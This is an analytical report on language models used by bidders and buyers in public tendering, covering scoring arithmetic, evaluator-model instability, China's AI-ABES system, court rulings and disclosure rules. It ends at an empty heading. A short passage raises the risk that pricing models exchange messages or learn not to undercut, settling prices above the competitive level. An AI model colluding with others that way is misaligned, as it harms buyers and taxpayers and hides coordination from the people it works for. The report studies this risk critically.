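# Language models on both sides of competitive tendering: gaming, collusion and look-alike bids

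## How tenders are scored and where language models enter

Public bodies normally make large purchases, such as a bridge or a payroll system, through competitive tendering. The buyer publishes what it wants, suppliers submit sealed offers by a deadline, and the buyer picks a winner under rules it announced in advance. The whole competition is called a tender, and a bid is one supplier's complete offer, made up of a written proposal and a price. Private companies also buy this way, with fewer legal duties. According to the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), a paper for competition officials from its mostly rich member countries, public purchasing accounts for about 13% of GDP and nearly 30% of government spending.

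Bidders and buyers now both use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A bidder's drafting model writes the proposal or helps to set the price. A buyer's evaluator model checks, summarises or scores the bids. Belden, a consultant who advises companies on large software contracts, wrote in August 2026 that vendors can increasingly assume that both the client's evaluation team and a model helping that team will read their proposals. Whether this changes who wins, and at what price, depends on how buyers score bids.

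### From requirements to award

A tender starts with a document that sets out what the supplier must deliver, by when and on what contract terms. It also lists the criteria for judging bids and the weight of each. Publishing the criteria protects bidders from a buyer who might otherwise change them to favour a friend. It also lets bidders see how their bids will be scored, and professional bid writers were tailoring bids to the criteria long before they had software to help.

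Suppliers then prepare their bids, which stay sealed until the deadline so that nobody can adjust a price in response to a rival's. After opening the bids, the buyer first checks that each one complies, for example that the firm sent the insurance certificate and signed declarations and that the product meets the mandatory specifications. A bid that fails is rejected, however low its price. Evaluators, usually a panel, read the remaining proposals and mark each answer on a scale, say from 0 for no answer to 5 for one that meets every requirement with convincing evidence. The weighted marks add up to the quality score. A formula turns the price into points, and the bid with the highest combined score wins.

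Losing bidders can then challenge the award before a court or review body, so any score may become evidence. Beriro (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) in public sector procurements*, points out that UK public buyers must be able to give the reasons for an award and the rationale behind each score. She argues that a score nobody can explain would be much easier to challenge, and she advises buyers against automating evaluation without legal support and strong in-house expertise. In *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs*, PubKGroup argues that a model's printed "reasoning" is a poor substitute for the documented, independent judgment that US federal procurement rules require, because that text does not necessarily relate to the final output.

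### What one point is worth

A common scoring rule gives 60 points to quality and 40 to price. The cheapest bid gets all 40 price points, and every other bid gets a share in proportion:

price points = 40 × (lowest price ÷ own price)

Take two bidders. Bidder A has the lower price, bidder B the better proposal.

| | Quality score (of 60) | Price | Price points (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
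| Bidder A | 48 | £1.00m | 40.0 | 88.0 |
| Bidder B | 52 | £1.10m | 36.4 | 88.4 |

B wins by about a third of a point, and the buyer pays £100,000 more for a proposal that its evaluators rated four points better. The extra money may well be properly spent if B's proposal really is that much better. But a one-point scoring error would be enough to reverse the award. If the panel had given B 51 out of 60 instead of 52, A would have won by 88.0 to 87.4.

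The rule also gives quality points a cash value. With 52 points, B could have charged up to about £1.11m and still beaten A, but with 51 it would have had to cut its price to about £1.08m. A quality point is therefore worth roughly £30,000 to the bidder near these prices, and a firm that gains three points through better phrasing alone can raise its price by about £90,000 without dropping in the ranking.

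The formula also lets a bidder with no hope of winning change which of the others wins, because it measures every price against the lowest one. Suppose B's quality score is 51, so that A is ahead. If a third firm then submits a very poor proposal at £0.80m, A's price points fall from 40 to 32 and B's fall from 36.4 to 29.1. A's total is now 80.0 and B's is 80.1, so B wins the contract without changing its bid.

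Real score sheets vary a lot. The score summary for the City of San Antonio's *RFP for System Integration Services for Ariba & S/4* (2026), a contract to set up business software, gives 60 points to quality, 15 to price and 25 to preference programmes for small, local and veteran-owned firms. (RFP stands for request for proposals, the American name for the document that opens this kind of tender.) IBM scored 52.00 for quality, Ernst & Young 32.25 and Accenture 28.13. Ernst & Young was cheapest and took all 15 price points, but IBM got 14.96, so their prices must have been almost the same. IBM beat Ernst & Young by 66.96 to 52.25 overall. The written proposals decided the result, and no ordinary marking error would close the quality gap of nearly 20 points. Small errors matter in close finishes like the one between A and B. A systematic bias towards one style of writing could matter in San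 Antonio too, since most of IBM's lead came from one item, the proposed plan, worth 40 points.

### Bid rigging and tacit collusion

All of this assumes that bidders compete. Bid rigging is an agreement among them about who will win or at what price. Pachnou (2026), in slides for an event in Iceland, describes it as collusion among actual or potential bidders in procurement, and notes that such agreements may be written or oral, formal or informal. Competition law prohibits them all.

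The techniques are old, and cartels combine them freely. In cover bidding, a firm submits a bid meant to lose, so that the tender looks contested. In bid suppression, it stays out or withdraws. In rotation, firms take turns winning, and in market sharing, they divide the wins by region or customer. A and B from the example could agree that A takes this contract and B the next. B submits a cover bid of £1.60m with the same good proposal as before and scores 87 points. A bids £1.40m and wins with 88. The buyer sees two serious proposals and a close result, but pays £300,000 more than it would have paid B in an honest contest.

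Tacit collusion gets prices up without any agreement. Each firm works out that if it undercuts today, its rivals will undercut tomorrow, and so nobody starts. The textbook version takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose *n* equally efficient firms meet in tender after tender. A contract at the high price brings a profit of Π, and a contract at the competitive price brings nothing. If everyone holds the high price, each firm wins one tender in *n* and expects Π/*n* each time. A firm that shaves its price takes the whole of Π once and then earns nothing, because the others cut their prices from then on. Write δ for the weight that the firm gives to profit from the next tender compared with profit from this one. Holding the price is worth (Π/*n*) ÷ (1 − δ), while undercutting is worth Π, so holding pays whenever

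δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

δ must reach at least 0.5 with two firms and 0.9 with ten. Frequent tenders raise δ because the next contract is never far away, so a buyer who returns to the same few suppliers every few months makes high prices easier to sustain. The same conditions favour cartels, because their members cannot sue one another for cheating, and an illegal agreement therefore also lasts only if its members find it worth keeping.

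The algebra leaves out, among other things, that suppliers differ in cost and that a firm can defect by writing a better proposal at the agreed price. Rivals may struggle to notice this kind of defection, and a threat to punish undercutting works only if they can see that it happened. Sealed bids hide prices until the award, but many governments publish the results afterwards. According to the OECD paper, publishing bids and bidders' names exposes corrupt officials to scrutiny, but research suggests that detailed, early disclosure also helps firms monitor each other and keep a cartel going.

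Tenders are attracting fewer bidders, at least in Europe, and more tenders attract only one, according to *Declining competition in public procurement* (2026) by Nevi, the Dutch association for purchasing professionals. *Fewer bidders can make public contracts harder for businesses and taxpayers* (Nordqvist, 2026) relays a similar warning from an October 2026 OECD report, which treats single bids and concentrated supplier markets as signals that a buyer should examine. OECD guidelines on bid rigging, updated in 2025, describe bidding patterns that may point to collusion. A screen is a statistical test that flags such patterns but does not prove wrongdoing. The Chinese city of Hefei has searched 200,000 bid documents for signs of rigging.

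### How a model puts a number on a proposal

To score an answer with a language model, the buyer's software assembles a text containing the tender question, the criterion, a description of what earns each mark, the bidder's answer, and an instruction to return a mark with reasons. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The mark is one of these tokens. Suppose that when the mark is due, the model gives "4" a probability of 55%, "3" a probability of 30% and "5" a probability of 15%. The average mark over many runs would be 3.85, but a single run would give a 4 only slightly more than half the time. If the question carries 15 of the 60 quality points, a bidder marked 3 instead of 4 loses 3 points, about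 eight times B's winning margin. Setting the software to always pick the most likely token reduces this variation but in practice does not always remove it, and changing the length of the instructions can also shift the mark. Averaging many runs evens out random variation, but it does not remove a consistent bias towards a certain kind of prose, because that bias affects every run.

Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers* summarises a 2026 experiment by McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo on 123 proposals from 31 IT tenders that the State of Ohio ran in 2023 and 2024. They had three models (OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1) score the proposals repeatedly and compared the results with the marks of the state's own evaluators. The models' marks were fairly stable and agreed well with the evaluators' on compliance matters, such as certifications and mandatory specifications.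 But on criteria that distinguish bidders, such as past experience, innovation or the approach to the work, the same proposal could get meaningfully different marks from one run to the next under the same instructions.

This instability matters because most serious bidders pass the compliance check, so the award depends on the part of the evaluation where the scores varied. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be more consistent. Human panels are inconsistent too, and agreement with a panel does not prove that a mark is right. Still, the problem does not seem limited to long, messy bids, as *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (2026) reports material volatility even in simple evaluation tasks. The Ohio study suggests using the model to screen for compliance, leaving the comparison of strong bids to people, and treating unstable scores as a sign that a proposal needs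 a closer human read.

### Who uses models in 2026

Among bidders, 79% of respondents to Loopio's *RFP Response Trends & Benchmarks* (2026) used generative AI somewhere in the response process during 2025, up from 68% in 2024 and 34% in 2023. Belden quotes the 79% figure. Loopio sells software for answering RFPs and ran the survey with the trade association for proposal managers. Of the 1,533 respondents, 69% were in North America and 20% in the UK, and they answer private buyers as well as public ones. Because the respondents write proposals for a living, the survey probably overstates use by a small builder who bids twice a year. Even if the share among all bidders is much lower, it is normal for them to draft with language models.

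Of the surveyed users, 62% generate specific answers with language models, 52% write first drafts and 38% analyse the quality of the proposal, in effect running a mock evaluation before the real one. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot are the most popular tools, at 57% each. Copilot has long relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so rival bidders with different subscriptions may well be drafting on the same base model, the underlying trained model on which several products can run.

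Improved win rates are not among the main benefits that teams report, which is roughly what one would expect if everybody's proposals improve together. There is also little sign yet of the large increase in bids that some buyers fear. The average team submitted 166 responses in 2025, more than the 153 in 2024 but fewer than the 175 in 2023.

Buyers' use of AI is harder to estimate because surveys of buyers count very different things. Consultancies report the highest figures. EFESO's *2026 GenAI Procurement Pulse Report* (2025) found that 93% of respondents had used generative AI at least once, which would include someone who had only asked a chatbot to tidy up an email. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Procurement Organizations Not “Fully Ready” to Leverage AI* cites a finding by the consultancy ProcureAbility that nearly 100% of procurement leaders report some use of AI.

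Public buyers look far more cautious. The *Public Procurement Benchmark Report* (2025), which a University of Connecticut researcher produced for NIGP, the American institute of public purchasing, covers 751 respondents in the United States and Canada. Only 21% allowed AI use and 6.6% had a formal AI policy. The most common uses were writing specifications and administrative work. NIGP's *The State of the Public Procurement Profession* (2026) put the share of US states with AI tools for bid drafting, fraud detection or analytics at 15–21%. That range comes from NASPO, the association of state procurement officials, whose own figure for 2024 is about 15%, or seven or eight states. The same NIGP report cites a global survey in which 36% of chief procurement officers had meaningful generative AI in place. In the *State of Public Procurement 2026 Report* (2026), a survey by another software vendor,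 Euna Solutions, 41% of respondents were not confident that their organisation was ready to adopt AI responsibly.

Few of these figures are specific to models that mark bids, the use that matters most here. The best indication is Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement*, a July 2026 list of 37 government projects. Nearly all classify spending, answer questions, draft documents or look for fraud, and only one, at South Africa's National Treasury, scores suppliers for contract awards. The OECD's *AI in public procurement* likewise finds that AI maturity among public buyers is fairly low.

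The exceptions are becoming more significant, however. In the United States, the Georgia Technology Authority (2025) has introduced a framework for using AI to evaluate vendors' responses against technical, financial and ethical criteria. NASPO reports that the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, has been testing its chatbot on proposal evaluation among other tasks. China has gone furthest, with a national programme that includes AI-assisted scoring of water projects in Zhejiang province. At the end of 2026, most bidders in the surveyed trades use models to write bids, and a small but serious minority of public buyers have begun to use them to score bids.

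This creates three risks. First, bidders may tailor their writing to score well with the evaluator model, gaining quality points, and the money those points are worth, without offering anything better. Second, prices may settle above the competitive benchmark because pricing models exchange messages, reason alike or learn not to undercut each other. The benchmark is the price expected if each bidder acted independently in its own interest. Third, firms that draft with similar models may submit homogenised bids, which are so alike that the quality score no longer separates good suppliers from poor ones, and price or noise in the marking decides the award.

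## Zhejiang's AI-assisted scoring of water projects

Zhejiang, a province on China's east coast, runs the best-documented evaluator model now in public use. The system, AI-ABES, helps expert panels judge bids for river works, seawalls and other water projects. 吉 (2026) described it in *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界*, an October article in the provincial Communist Party newspaper, the *Zhejiang Daily*. The article draws mostly on officials and engineers in the water sector. The provincial water department built AI-ABES with the data bureau and Qianjiang Laboratory. Districts such as Chun'an and Shangyu have used it since April 2026, and it has been in use across the province since September. The department wants it to cover every water tender in Zhejiang by the end of the year.

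Officials say that in a ten-hour evaluation, experts may spend seven hours checking qualifications, past contracts and staff, which leaves three for comparing the engineering. Experts must make up at least two thirds of the panel and are drawn at random, so a river specialist may have to judge a reservoir, or a cost estimator a construction plan. Such experts tend to score by intuition, and the department worries that this much discretion could help those who take bribes hide it.

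In the Zhejiang city of Jiangshan, 26 firms once bid for a city lighting contract. *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* (吕, 2026) reports that years later the anti-corruption office ran the records through its software, which flagged that the winner had ordinary credentials but marks well above average. Investigators found that the firm's owner had paid 500,000 yuan in bribes through a local official, Feng Jiang. Reuters adds that Feng acted as a middleman for bidders who wanted to bribe panel members. AI-ABES is meant both to help honest experts and to restrain corrupt ones, which is hard to do well with one tool.

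### A general model and 2,000 rules

The developers took Alibaba's Qwen as the base model, prepared it with texts on water-industry standards, added software that reads scanned pages, and turned the industry's review rules into code. More than 30 water experts spent about six months producing over 2,000 review rules and nearly 200,000 items of annotated text covering 15 types of structure, such as dams, seawalls and tunnels.

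Much of the annotation taught the model where to look in a bid. Given a criterion about keeping the site safe during floods, a general model may search the wrong chapter, miss an answer that is there, or find a single sentence and be unable to tell whether it counts. The annotators marked where in a bid each point belongs, what counts as addressing it, and what counts as addressing it well. The last of these is a judgment of quality, so the experts' preferences went into the system along with their knowledge.

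To limit individual bias, two experts annotated each point independently, and a third settled any disagreement. Each expert saw only a random subset of the scoring points, so no single annotator knows the whole scheme or could sell it to a bidder. This sensible procedure should remove most personal quirks, but it cannot remove a preference that the whole profession shares. For example, if water engineers in general distrust an unfamiliar type of dam, the third expert will agree with the other two.

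### 288 bids in 29 minutes

The most detailed example is a contract for improving the flow and surroundings of urban rivers in Shangyu, a district of Shaoxing, which attracted 288 bidders. The software decrypted all their files in 20 minutes, and the whole opening procedure took 36 minutes. The system then checked each bid against the tender's requirements, which it had split into 26 items and 122 checkpoints. This took 29 minutes, or about six seconds per bid. An expert needs around ten minutes per bid, or 48 hours for all 288. 吉 reports a 49-fold gain in speed, but these figures imply a gain closer to 100-fold.

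The stated accuracy of 99.9% could refer to individual judgments or to whole bids. With 288 bids and 122 checkpoints, the system made about 35,000 judgments. If 99.9% of those were right, about 35 were wrong. Spread at random, these errors would affect about 33 bids, or one in nine, because a bid is free of errors only if all 122 judgments are right (0.999¹²² ≈ 0.885). If instead the system handled 99.9% of bids without any error, it probably made no mistakes in Shangyu.

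A wrong "fail" can eliminate the best offer before anyone has read its technical proposal, but experts can recheck every fail by hand if there are not too many. A wrong "pass" can let an unqualified firm win, and it is harder to find because nobody is going to reread 35,000 results. Even so, a tired panel may well have made more mistakes by its two-hundredth bid. The account omits the experts' own error rate, which is needed to judge the 99.9% figure.

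Next, the system checks the bidder's credentials. It compares the past contracts and credit record that a firm claims with the province's tendering platform and the water department's database of firms' histories. For work done in other provinces, officials write to ask for confirmation. This check may be the most useful thing AI-ABES does, and it is also the hardest to game, because a better-written bid does not change the firm's records.

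The technical proposal comes next, with the construction plan and the main engineering solutions. Judgment counts most in this part of the bid, and AI-ABES officially has only an advisory role. It analyses the text and gives the experts reference comments but no score, and the experts award the marks.

### What the 5.1% figure can show

In an earlier pilot, the experts' marks deviated from the system's assessment by 5.1% on average. That was more than 75% lower than before the experts had the system's help, so the deviation must previously have been above 20%. An official at the water department compared the system to a ruler shared by all the experts.

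The 5.1% figure is a little puzzling, because a percentage deviation has to be calculated against a number, and the system is supposed to give only comments on technical proposals. Perhaps the figure covers only the items that the system does mark, in which case it is not very impressive, since many of those items have a right answer. Or perhaps the system calculates a technical mark in the background and does not show it to the experts. It would then be scoring the proposals after all, and using the scores to assess the experts.

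Even if the measure is sound, closer agreement could mean that the experts became more consistent or that they deferred to the machine. Suppose an expert moves some way from their own mark towards the system's:

final mark = (1 − *w*) × own mark + *w* × system's mark

Here *w* is the weight that the expert gives to the system. The gap that remains is (1 − *w*) times the original gap, so *w* = 0.75 cuts the deviation by exactly 75%, whether or not anybody's judgment has improved. Say that an expert would give a proposal 80 out of 100 and the system puts it at 60. After reading the comments, the expert settles on 65, and the gap falls from 20 to 5. If the comments pointed out a real flaw and the proposal deserved 60, the system has corrected a large error. If the proposal deserved 80 and the system misread an unusual design, the bidder has lost 15 points for nothing. The deviation figures are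 identical in the two cases. (Real experts see comments and not a number, but a comment that lists two missing items and a weak schedule makes the number fairly easy to guess.)

Closer agreement among the experts can't show whether the comments improve their judgement, because experts who defer to the same comments will also agree more. A better test would have experts mark each proposal before and after seeing the comments, then ask senior engineers who know neither mark to judge the proposals whose marks moved most. A trial could also include some deliberately wrong comments and count how many experts follow them. 吉 reports no test of this kind. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that panels in Hefei unanimously adopted the AI's findings in 91.17% of 657 reviewed cases, but this too could reflect either sound judgement or deference.

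Zhejiang's review process gives a reason to suspect that experts sometimes defer to the system. After an assisted evaluation, officials hold a review, and large deviations go into the authorities' supervision and credit records. The department says that deviation warnings are meant to make experts more careful, not to replace their judgment. But an honest expert who believes the system has underrated a bid is safer going along with it, because no warning appears and nobody asks questions even if the system is wrong. If she departs from it, she may have to explain herself to officials even if she is right, and she gains nothing personally when the better contractor wins.

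The stakes for experts are also rising. 魏 (2026), in *水利部出台新规加强评标专家管理*, reported in November that the national water ministry had issued 40 articles of rules on selecting, managing and punishing evaluation experts. The rules cover misconduct, not disagreement with software, but experts worried about their records may still be reluctant to disagree with it.

The reviews do help expose bribery. A bribed expert has to depart from an honest assessment to earn the bribe, and under this system the departure is visible within days, whereas in Jiangshan it took years to come to light. Zhejiang could probably keep most of that benefit and reduce the pressure to conform if it also reviewed a random sample of experts who agreed with the system, and cleared those who disagreed for good reasons without leaving any mark on their records.

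### Who decides under national policy

AI-ABES is an early product of a national campaign. On 10 February 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, and seven other bodies published opinions on AI in tendering, a form of central guidance that local governments have to put into practice. Zhu (2026), in *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness*, counts 20 uses in six stages, from drawing up the tender to supervision after the award. During 2026, selected provinces and cities should begin to use AI for the most important tasks, including checking tender documents, assisting evaluation and spotting bid rigging. By the end of 2027, its use should extend to more tasks and to the whole country.

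The opinions leave some doubt about whether AI or human experts should be in charge. Reuters reports that the tools should generate recommendations with "human-like" reasoning and also supervise the decisions of evaluation panels. Li Chao, a spokesperson for the planning agency, had earlier talked of moving from evaluation dominated by people to "AI-led review with human assistance" (quoted by Zhu). Zhejiang's rule instead has experts decide with help from AI. Chinese law supports Zhejiang's approach, because it assigns evaluation to the panel, and *评标专家和评标专家库管理办法*, the national rules on evaluation experts, provides that they serve in an independent capacity.

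In practice the two formulas may be closer than they sound. If experts seldom change what the system proposes and must justify any change, the system leads under either formula, and the experts are legally responsible for its conclusions. Supervision during the evaluation would add to the pressure on experts to accept the system's proposals. In 凤凰网's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026), Wang Conghu, a procurement scholar at Renmin University, says AI is moving toward such supervision.

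The city of Changzhou, in neighbouring Jiangsu, has a stricter arrangement than Zhejiang's. *关于在我市房屋建筑和市政基础设施工程招标投标领域推行应用智能辅助评标的通知*, a notice on building and municipal works, lets buyers choose whether to use the city's assisted evaluation system, but those who do should accept its results on objective items. This is more transparent than Zhejiang's arrangement in one respect, because a losing bidder knows which part of the result came from the machine. The system relies on comparing structured data, so it may not involve a language model.

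### Printers, licences and other objective items

The island province of Hainan has gone further than Zhejiang, though on a much easier purchase. 中国政府采购报's *海南首例政府采购全流程AI评审落地* (2026) reports that the province used AI for the entire review of a framework agreement for multifunction printers, which covered 14 packages and drew 168 suppliers. The AI checked eligibility, compliance, technical specifications and price adjustments. The specifications comprised 1,014 items with 6,453 checkpoints. The review took two and a half hours, over ten hours less than a manual one, and experts who rechecked it agreed with 99% of the results.

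If that percentage refers to the checkpoints, the experts disagreed with the AI on about 65 of them. As in Zhejiang, the experts could see the AI's answers, but deference is less of a concern here because anyone with doubts can check the data sheet to see whether a printer produces 30 pages a minute. Hainan's result is strong evidence about reading specifications at scale, but very weak evidence about whether a model can tell a good flood-control plan from a mediocre one.

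Guangzhou and Shijiazhuang use AI to score only the objective part of a bid. In Guangzhou, the system marks the objective items in some construction tenders and experts confirm the marks. 陈 (2026), in *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”*, gives its accuracy as above 93%, which is low for questions with definite answers. If the figure applies to single items, a bid with 20 of them would contain more than one error on average, so the experts need to check the marks carefully before confirming them.

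Shijiazhuang's software makes such a check easy. Since May 2026 it has screened bids on 18 objective items, such as whether the business licence is valid and the project manager qualified, and looked for grounds to reject them. When an expert clicks on a finding, the software shows the page of the bid it is based on, so an expert who suspects a mistake can settle the matter in seconds. Experts can change any result, and the system logs every step. 河北新闻网's *AI+“双盲”，企业点赞“很阳光”* (2026) reports that a panel of five checked the qualifications of 29 bidders in under an hour and a half, where a full manual check would have taken at least three hours. AI-ABES's comments on an engineering plan can't be checked this quickly, so an expert who disagrees with them can only argue against them.

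AI-assisted evaluation of more complex bids is spreading nonetheless. In August, 扬子晚报's *AI评标15分钟完成！全省首个水利“机器管招投标”项目在连落地* (2026) reported that the AI evaluation took 15 minutes in Jiangsu's first machine-managed water tender, in Lianyungang.

### Novel designs and drafting tools

Zeng Zhen, chief engineer of a Zhejiang water design institute, told 吉 that the system identifies the relatively best solution, not the absolute best, and may underrate an innovative design that goes beyond the historical data. He also said that hardly any two water projects are alike, and that a sluice gate alone involves over 80 independent parameters. He argued that, given this variety, a system that works for water should be worth copying elsewhere. The variety is also a reason for caution, because the less projects resemble one another, the less an evaluator can learn from past bids about the next project.

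A bidder who expects this will submit the conventional design, even if an unusual one would be cheaper to build or last longer. The accuracy and deviation figures would not show the loss, because the better design would never appear in a bid. An expert who recognises a good new idea is the obvious safeguard, but is also the person most likely to set off a deviation warning.

吉 also concedes that bidders may work out what the system scores highly and use AI to write proposals to match. The article compares this to a contest of spear and shield, in which the developers must keep updating the model and the rules. Updates should help, but if the system's standards shift from month to month, different proposals may score well in two tenders with the same published criteria, and bidders will find it harder to know what the buyer wants.

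Tools for writing such proposals are already on sale, and the national policy encourages some of them, since its 20 uses include helping bidders plan a bid and check its compliance. 华龙网's *AI投标灵在重庆正式发布 垂直大模型延伸至投标实操全流程* (2026) covers the September launch of AI投标灵 (roughly, "AI bidding wizard") by a Chongqing data company and a Baidu subsidiary. A firm loads its certificates, past contracts and old proposals into the software, which then splits the tender document into eligibility requirements, specifications, scoring rules and grounds for rejection. A model writes a first draft from the firm's own material. Before submission, the software checks for omissions, expired certificates and departures from the specifications, and suggests corrections.

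The sellers advertise that the product can process a 500-page tender document in five minutes and help draft a bid of 300,000 Chinese characters (several hundred pages) in ten minutes. They cite over 30,000 individual users and more than 100 corporate customers, and say that people still decide strategy and make the final decisions. These are sales claims, but they make fairly clear what a Chinese bidder can buy. The Chongqing company also presented a tendering platform for buyers at the same event, so it serves both bidders and buyers.

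Tools like this should reduce the number of good firms that lose a contract over a missing signature. But as more bidders run the same compliance checks as the buyer, the award will depend even more on the technical proposal, where there is the least evidence that AI-ABES works. Faster drafting may also bring in more bids. With 288 bidders, the average firm in Shangyu had about a 0.35% chance of winning, and a firm that would hardly spend weeks on a bid with those odds may well spend ten minutes on one. A panel that faces several hundred long proposals will find it difficult to do without the AI's assessments.

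## AI-written bids before courts and under disclosure rules

Buyers in Europe and the United States mostly let bidders use language models to draft bids, but they hold bidders responsible for the result and increasingly ask them to disclose that they used a model. The leading court ruling, from Italy, was mainly about another issue, but lawyers cite it as permission to write bids with ChatGPT.

### The hospital cleaning contract in Umbria

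Consip, Italy's central purchasing company, ran a tender for cleaning and disinfecting health-service buildings in Umbria. On one lot, Dussmann Service came first, a partnership led by Samsic Italia came second, and both won places on the contract. Romeo Gestioni came third, did not win a place, and asked the regional administrative court for Lazio to annul the award. Genuessi (2025) sets out the arguments in *L'impiego dell'intelligenza artificiale nel giudizio di anomalia dell'offerta*.

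Much of Romeo's case was unrelated to AI. Romeo argued that both winning bids were too low to be credible, that Dussmann had left out the labour cost of 22 of 45 items, and that Dussmann had promised cleaners with at least three years' experience but later planned to use apprentices for many tasks. The AI complaint concerned five quality criteria on which Dussmann had said it would use AI, naming ChatGPT-4. Romeo objected to the "very high" marks, apparently 16 points, that the panel had given for this. It said the panel had accepted without investigation that AI would be useful in a cleaning service, and that behind the proposal's technical and sometimes cryptic language were abstract models that nobody had shown to work. It also said Dussmann's €1.63 million for "other costs" should have been about €4.5 million, partly because the AI would need a sophisticated network of sensors.

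Romeo was in effect accusing Dussmann of writing to please the human evaluators. The court rejected the claim in March 2025 (ruling no. 4546). It found that Dussmann planned a specific, limited use of AI as extra support for statistics and data processing, and that such tools were already in common use. On cost, the buyer had twice asked both winners to justify their low prices and had accepted the second set of explanations. Romeo's lawyers had also questioned ChatGPT to try to show that Dussmann's plans were impossible, but this did not impress the judges.

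On 20 October 2025, Section III of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, rejected an appeal in ruling no. 8092. The facts in *AI in tenders*, the law firm Bird & Bird's account of the ruling, match Genuessi's so closely that this is almost certainly the same dispute. The judges found that the panel had based the winner's score on several aspects of the bid, not on AI alone, and had weighed them in a consistent and informed way. The panel had given bidders who did not plan to use AI a higher mark on at least one key criterion, the organisational model. The judges added that a challenger who calls a technical promise unworkable must prove it with specific, verifiable demonstrations.

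This requires fairly little of evaluators. They have to examine the bid seriously and weigh its parts sensibly, and their marks stand unless they are manifestly illogical. Bird & Bird advise buyers to go further and write measurable service targets, functional tests and periodic audits into the specification, so that bidders get credit for what their technology achieves and not for mentioning it. That seems sensible, and it would have given the buyer in Umbria a much better answer to Romeo.

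Bird & Bird also describe the winner as having used ChatGPT "in preparing its bid". Furcolo (2026), in *L'AI nelle gare BIM e la prova del controllo umano*, similarly cites the ruling for the view that using AI to write a proposal is no ground for exclusion. But on Genuessi's account, Dussmann declared AI mainly as part of the cleaning service, so the judges did not have to decide whether a model may write the proposal. Their reasoning probably applies to AI-written proposals too. If courts assess the offer as a whole even when AI is part of the service, they would seem to have little reason to be stricter when AI writes the text.

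A losing bidder who suspects that a rival won on polished prose would find the award even harder to challenge, because the Umbrian panel scored by pairwise comparison. Evaluators using this method compare each bid with every other on a criterion and record which they prefer and how strongly, and a formula turns the preferences into points. Ten bids would mean 45 comparisons per criterion. Italian courts treat the recorded preferences as the reasons for the score and will not review individual judgments if the panel applied the method correctly. If evaluators slightly favoured the smoother text in every pair, the file would contain nothing for the loser to challenge.

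### A missed clause in Lower Saxony

*ChatGPT instead of an expert?*, by von Rauch, describes a German case in which a bidder used a chatbot for reading. The procurement tribunal of Lower Saxony, which hears bidders' complaints in that state, decided the case on 28 April 2025 (VgK-14/2025). Von Rauch works for Forgent AI, which sells tender software.

A public buyer wanted chatbots and voice bots under a framework agreement, a contract that sets terms for later orders. One bidder used only ChatGPT 4.5 to review the tender documents. The model found no errors, so the firm submitted its bid. It complained only after losing that the documents contained serious errors, including a missing maximum quantity. The European Court of Justice has required such a maximum since 2021 at the latest, because without one a buyer could keep ordering under an old contract and never hold a new competition.

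German law requires bidders to raise any recognisable error before the submission deadline, so that a firm cannot keep quiet about a flaw, wait for the result and use the flaw only if it loses. The bidder argued that it learned of the problem only after taking legal advice. The tribunal answered that a company experienced in procurement could have recognised the omission, and that when a firm relies on a language model instead of a lawyer, "errors made by that model are attributable to the company". It dismissed the main complaints as inadmissible.

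von Rauch concludes that bidders should combine specialised AI with expert advice, and claims that specialised tools find relevant passages with nearly 100% accuracy, against 50–70% for general chatbots. She offers no evidence for these figures, and the decision gives specialised tools no special protection. Since the test was whether an experienced bidder could have spotted the error, a firm whose expensive tool missed it would presumably have lost too.

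The decision also matters to competitors and taxpayers. If several bidders use the same model to check the documents, they may all miss the same unlawful clause, and none of them will object to the buyer before the deadline.

### What bidders have to declare

Courts see only the few bids that end in a dispute, but disclosure rules are meant to work earlier, while the buyer is still choosing. The UK Government's *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024), a policy note published that March, gave buyers optional questions to put to bidders. Its successor, the UK Government's *PPN 017* (2025), has applied since 24 February 2025 to tenders under the new Procurement Act. It updates the terminology but not the policy. It covers central government departments and their agencies, and other public buyers may follow it.

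The note contains three sample questions. The first asks whether the bidder used AI, including language models, for any part of its submission, and provides space for details. The second is an alternative to the first and asks the bidder to list each use. Both also ask the bidder to confirm that it checked AI-assisted answers for accuracy. The third asks whether AI will form part of the product or service.

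Buyers should use the answers for information only, not to score or assess the bid. They may ask and score other questions about AI if these are relevant to the contract and the tender documents explain the scoring. The answers can still lead to extra checks on AI-assisted bids, such as site visits, clarification questions or presentations, which the note suggests buyers may need to establish that the supplier can do the work.

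Italy has made disclosure nearly standard. The national anti-corruption authority (ANAC)'s *Delibera n. 148 del 1° aprile 2026* (2026) added an AI declaration to the model documents for larger service and supply contracts. Bidders state whether they used AI for the technical proposal and whether they will use it to deliver the contract. Professionals such as engineers must also name the systems and the parts of the proposal concerned, and ensure that human intellectual work prevails. ANAC notes that the procurement code requires buyers to follow the model documents or give reasons for departing from them.

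Using AI earns no bonus points. ANAC official Alberto Cucchiarelli explained that AI supports the professional's work and does not replace it (Frontera, 2026, *Progettazione, nel prossimo bando-tipo dell'Anac più spazio all'intelligenza artificiale*). He called the rules a first step that does not solve every problem, and thought that buyers, too, should disclose the tasks they give to AI.

The US Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)*, a 2026 document from an in-house team called The LAB, attributes a large number of weak submissions to AI, especially where the first stage of a tender requires only a short written answer. It cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies saw 40% more proposals, nearly 90% of them non-compliant. Loopio's survey, however, shows little sign of such an increase. Both could be right if the extra proposals come from newcomers without a professional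 bid team.

Under FAIR's sample clause, a vendor must state whether AI helped prepare any part of the proposal, including the pricing. The vendor must also name the tool, describe what it did and explain how people checked the output. A vendor that fails to disclose may become ineligible for the award. The agency may run AI-detection software, or interview the vendor by phone and consider the answers in its evaluation. FAIR is meant to help evaluators judge the expertise behind the text, whereas the UK note tries to keep disclosure from affecting the score. FAIR is not binding and describes itself as "merely an idea or opinion of The LAB".

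### The objection to asking

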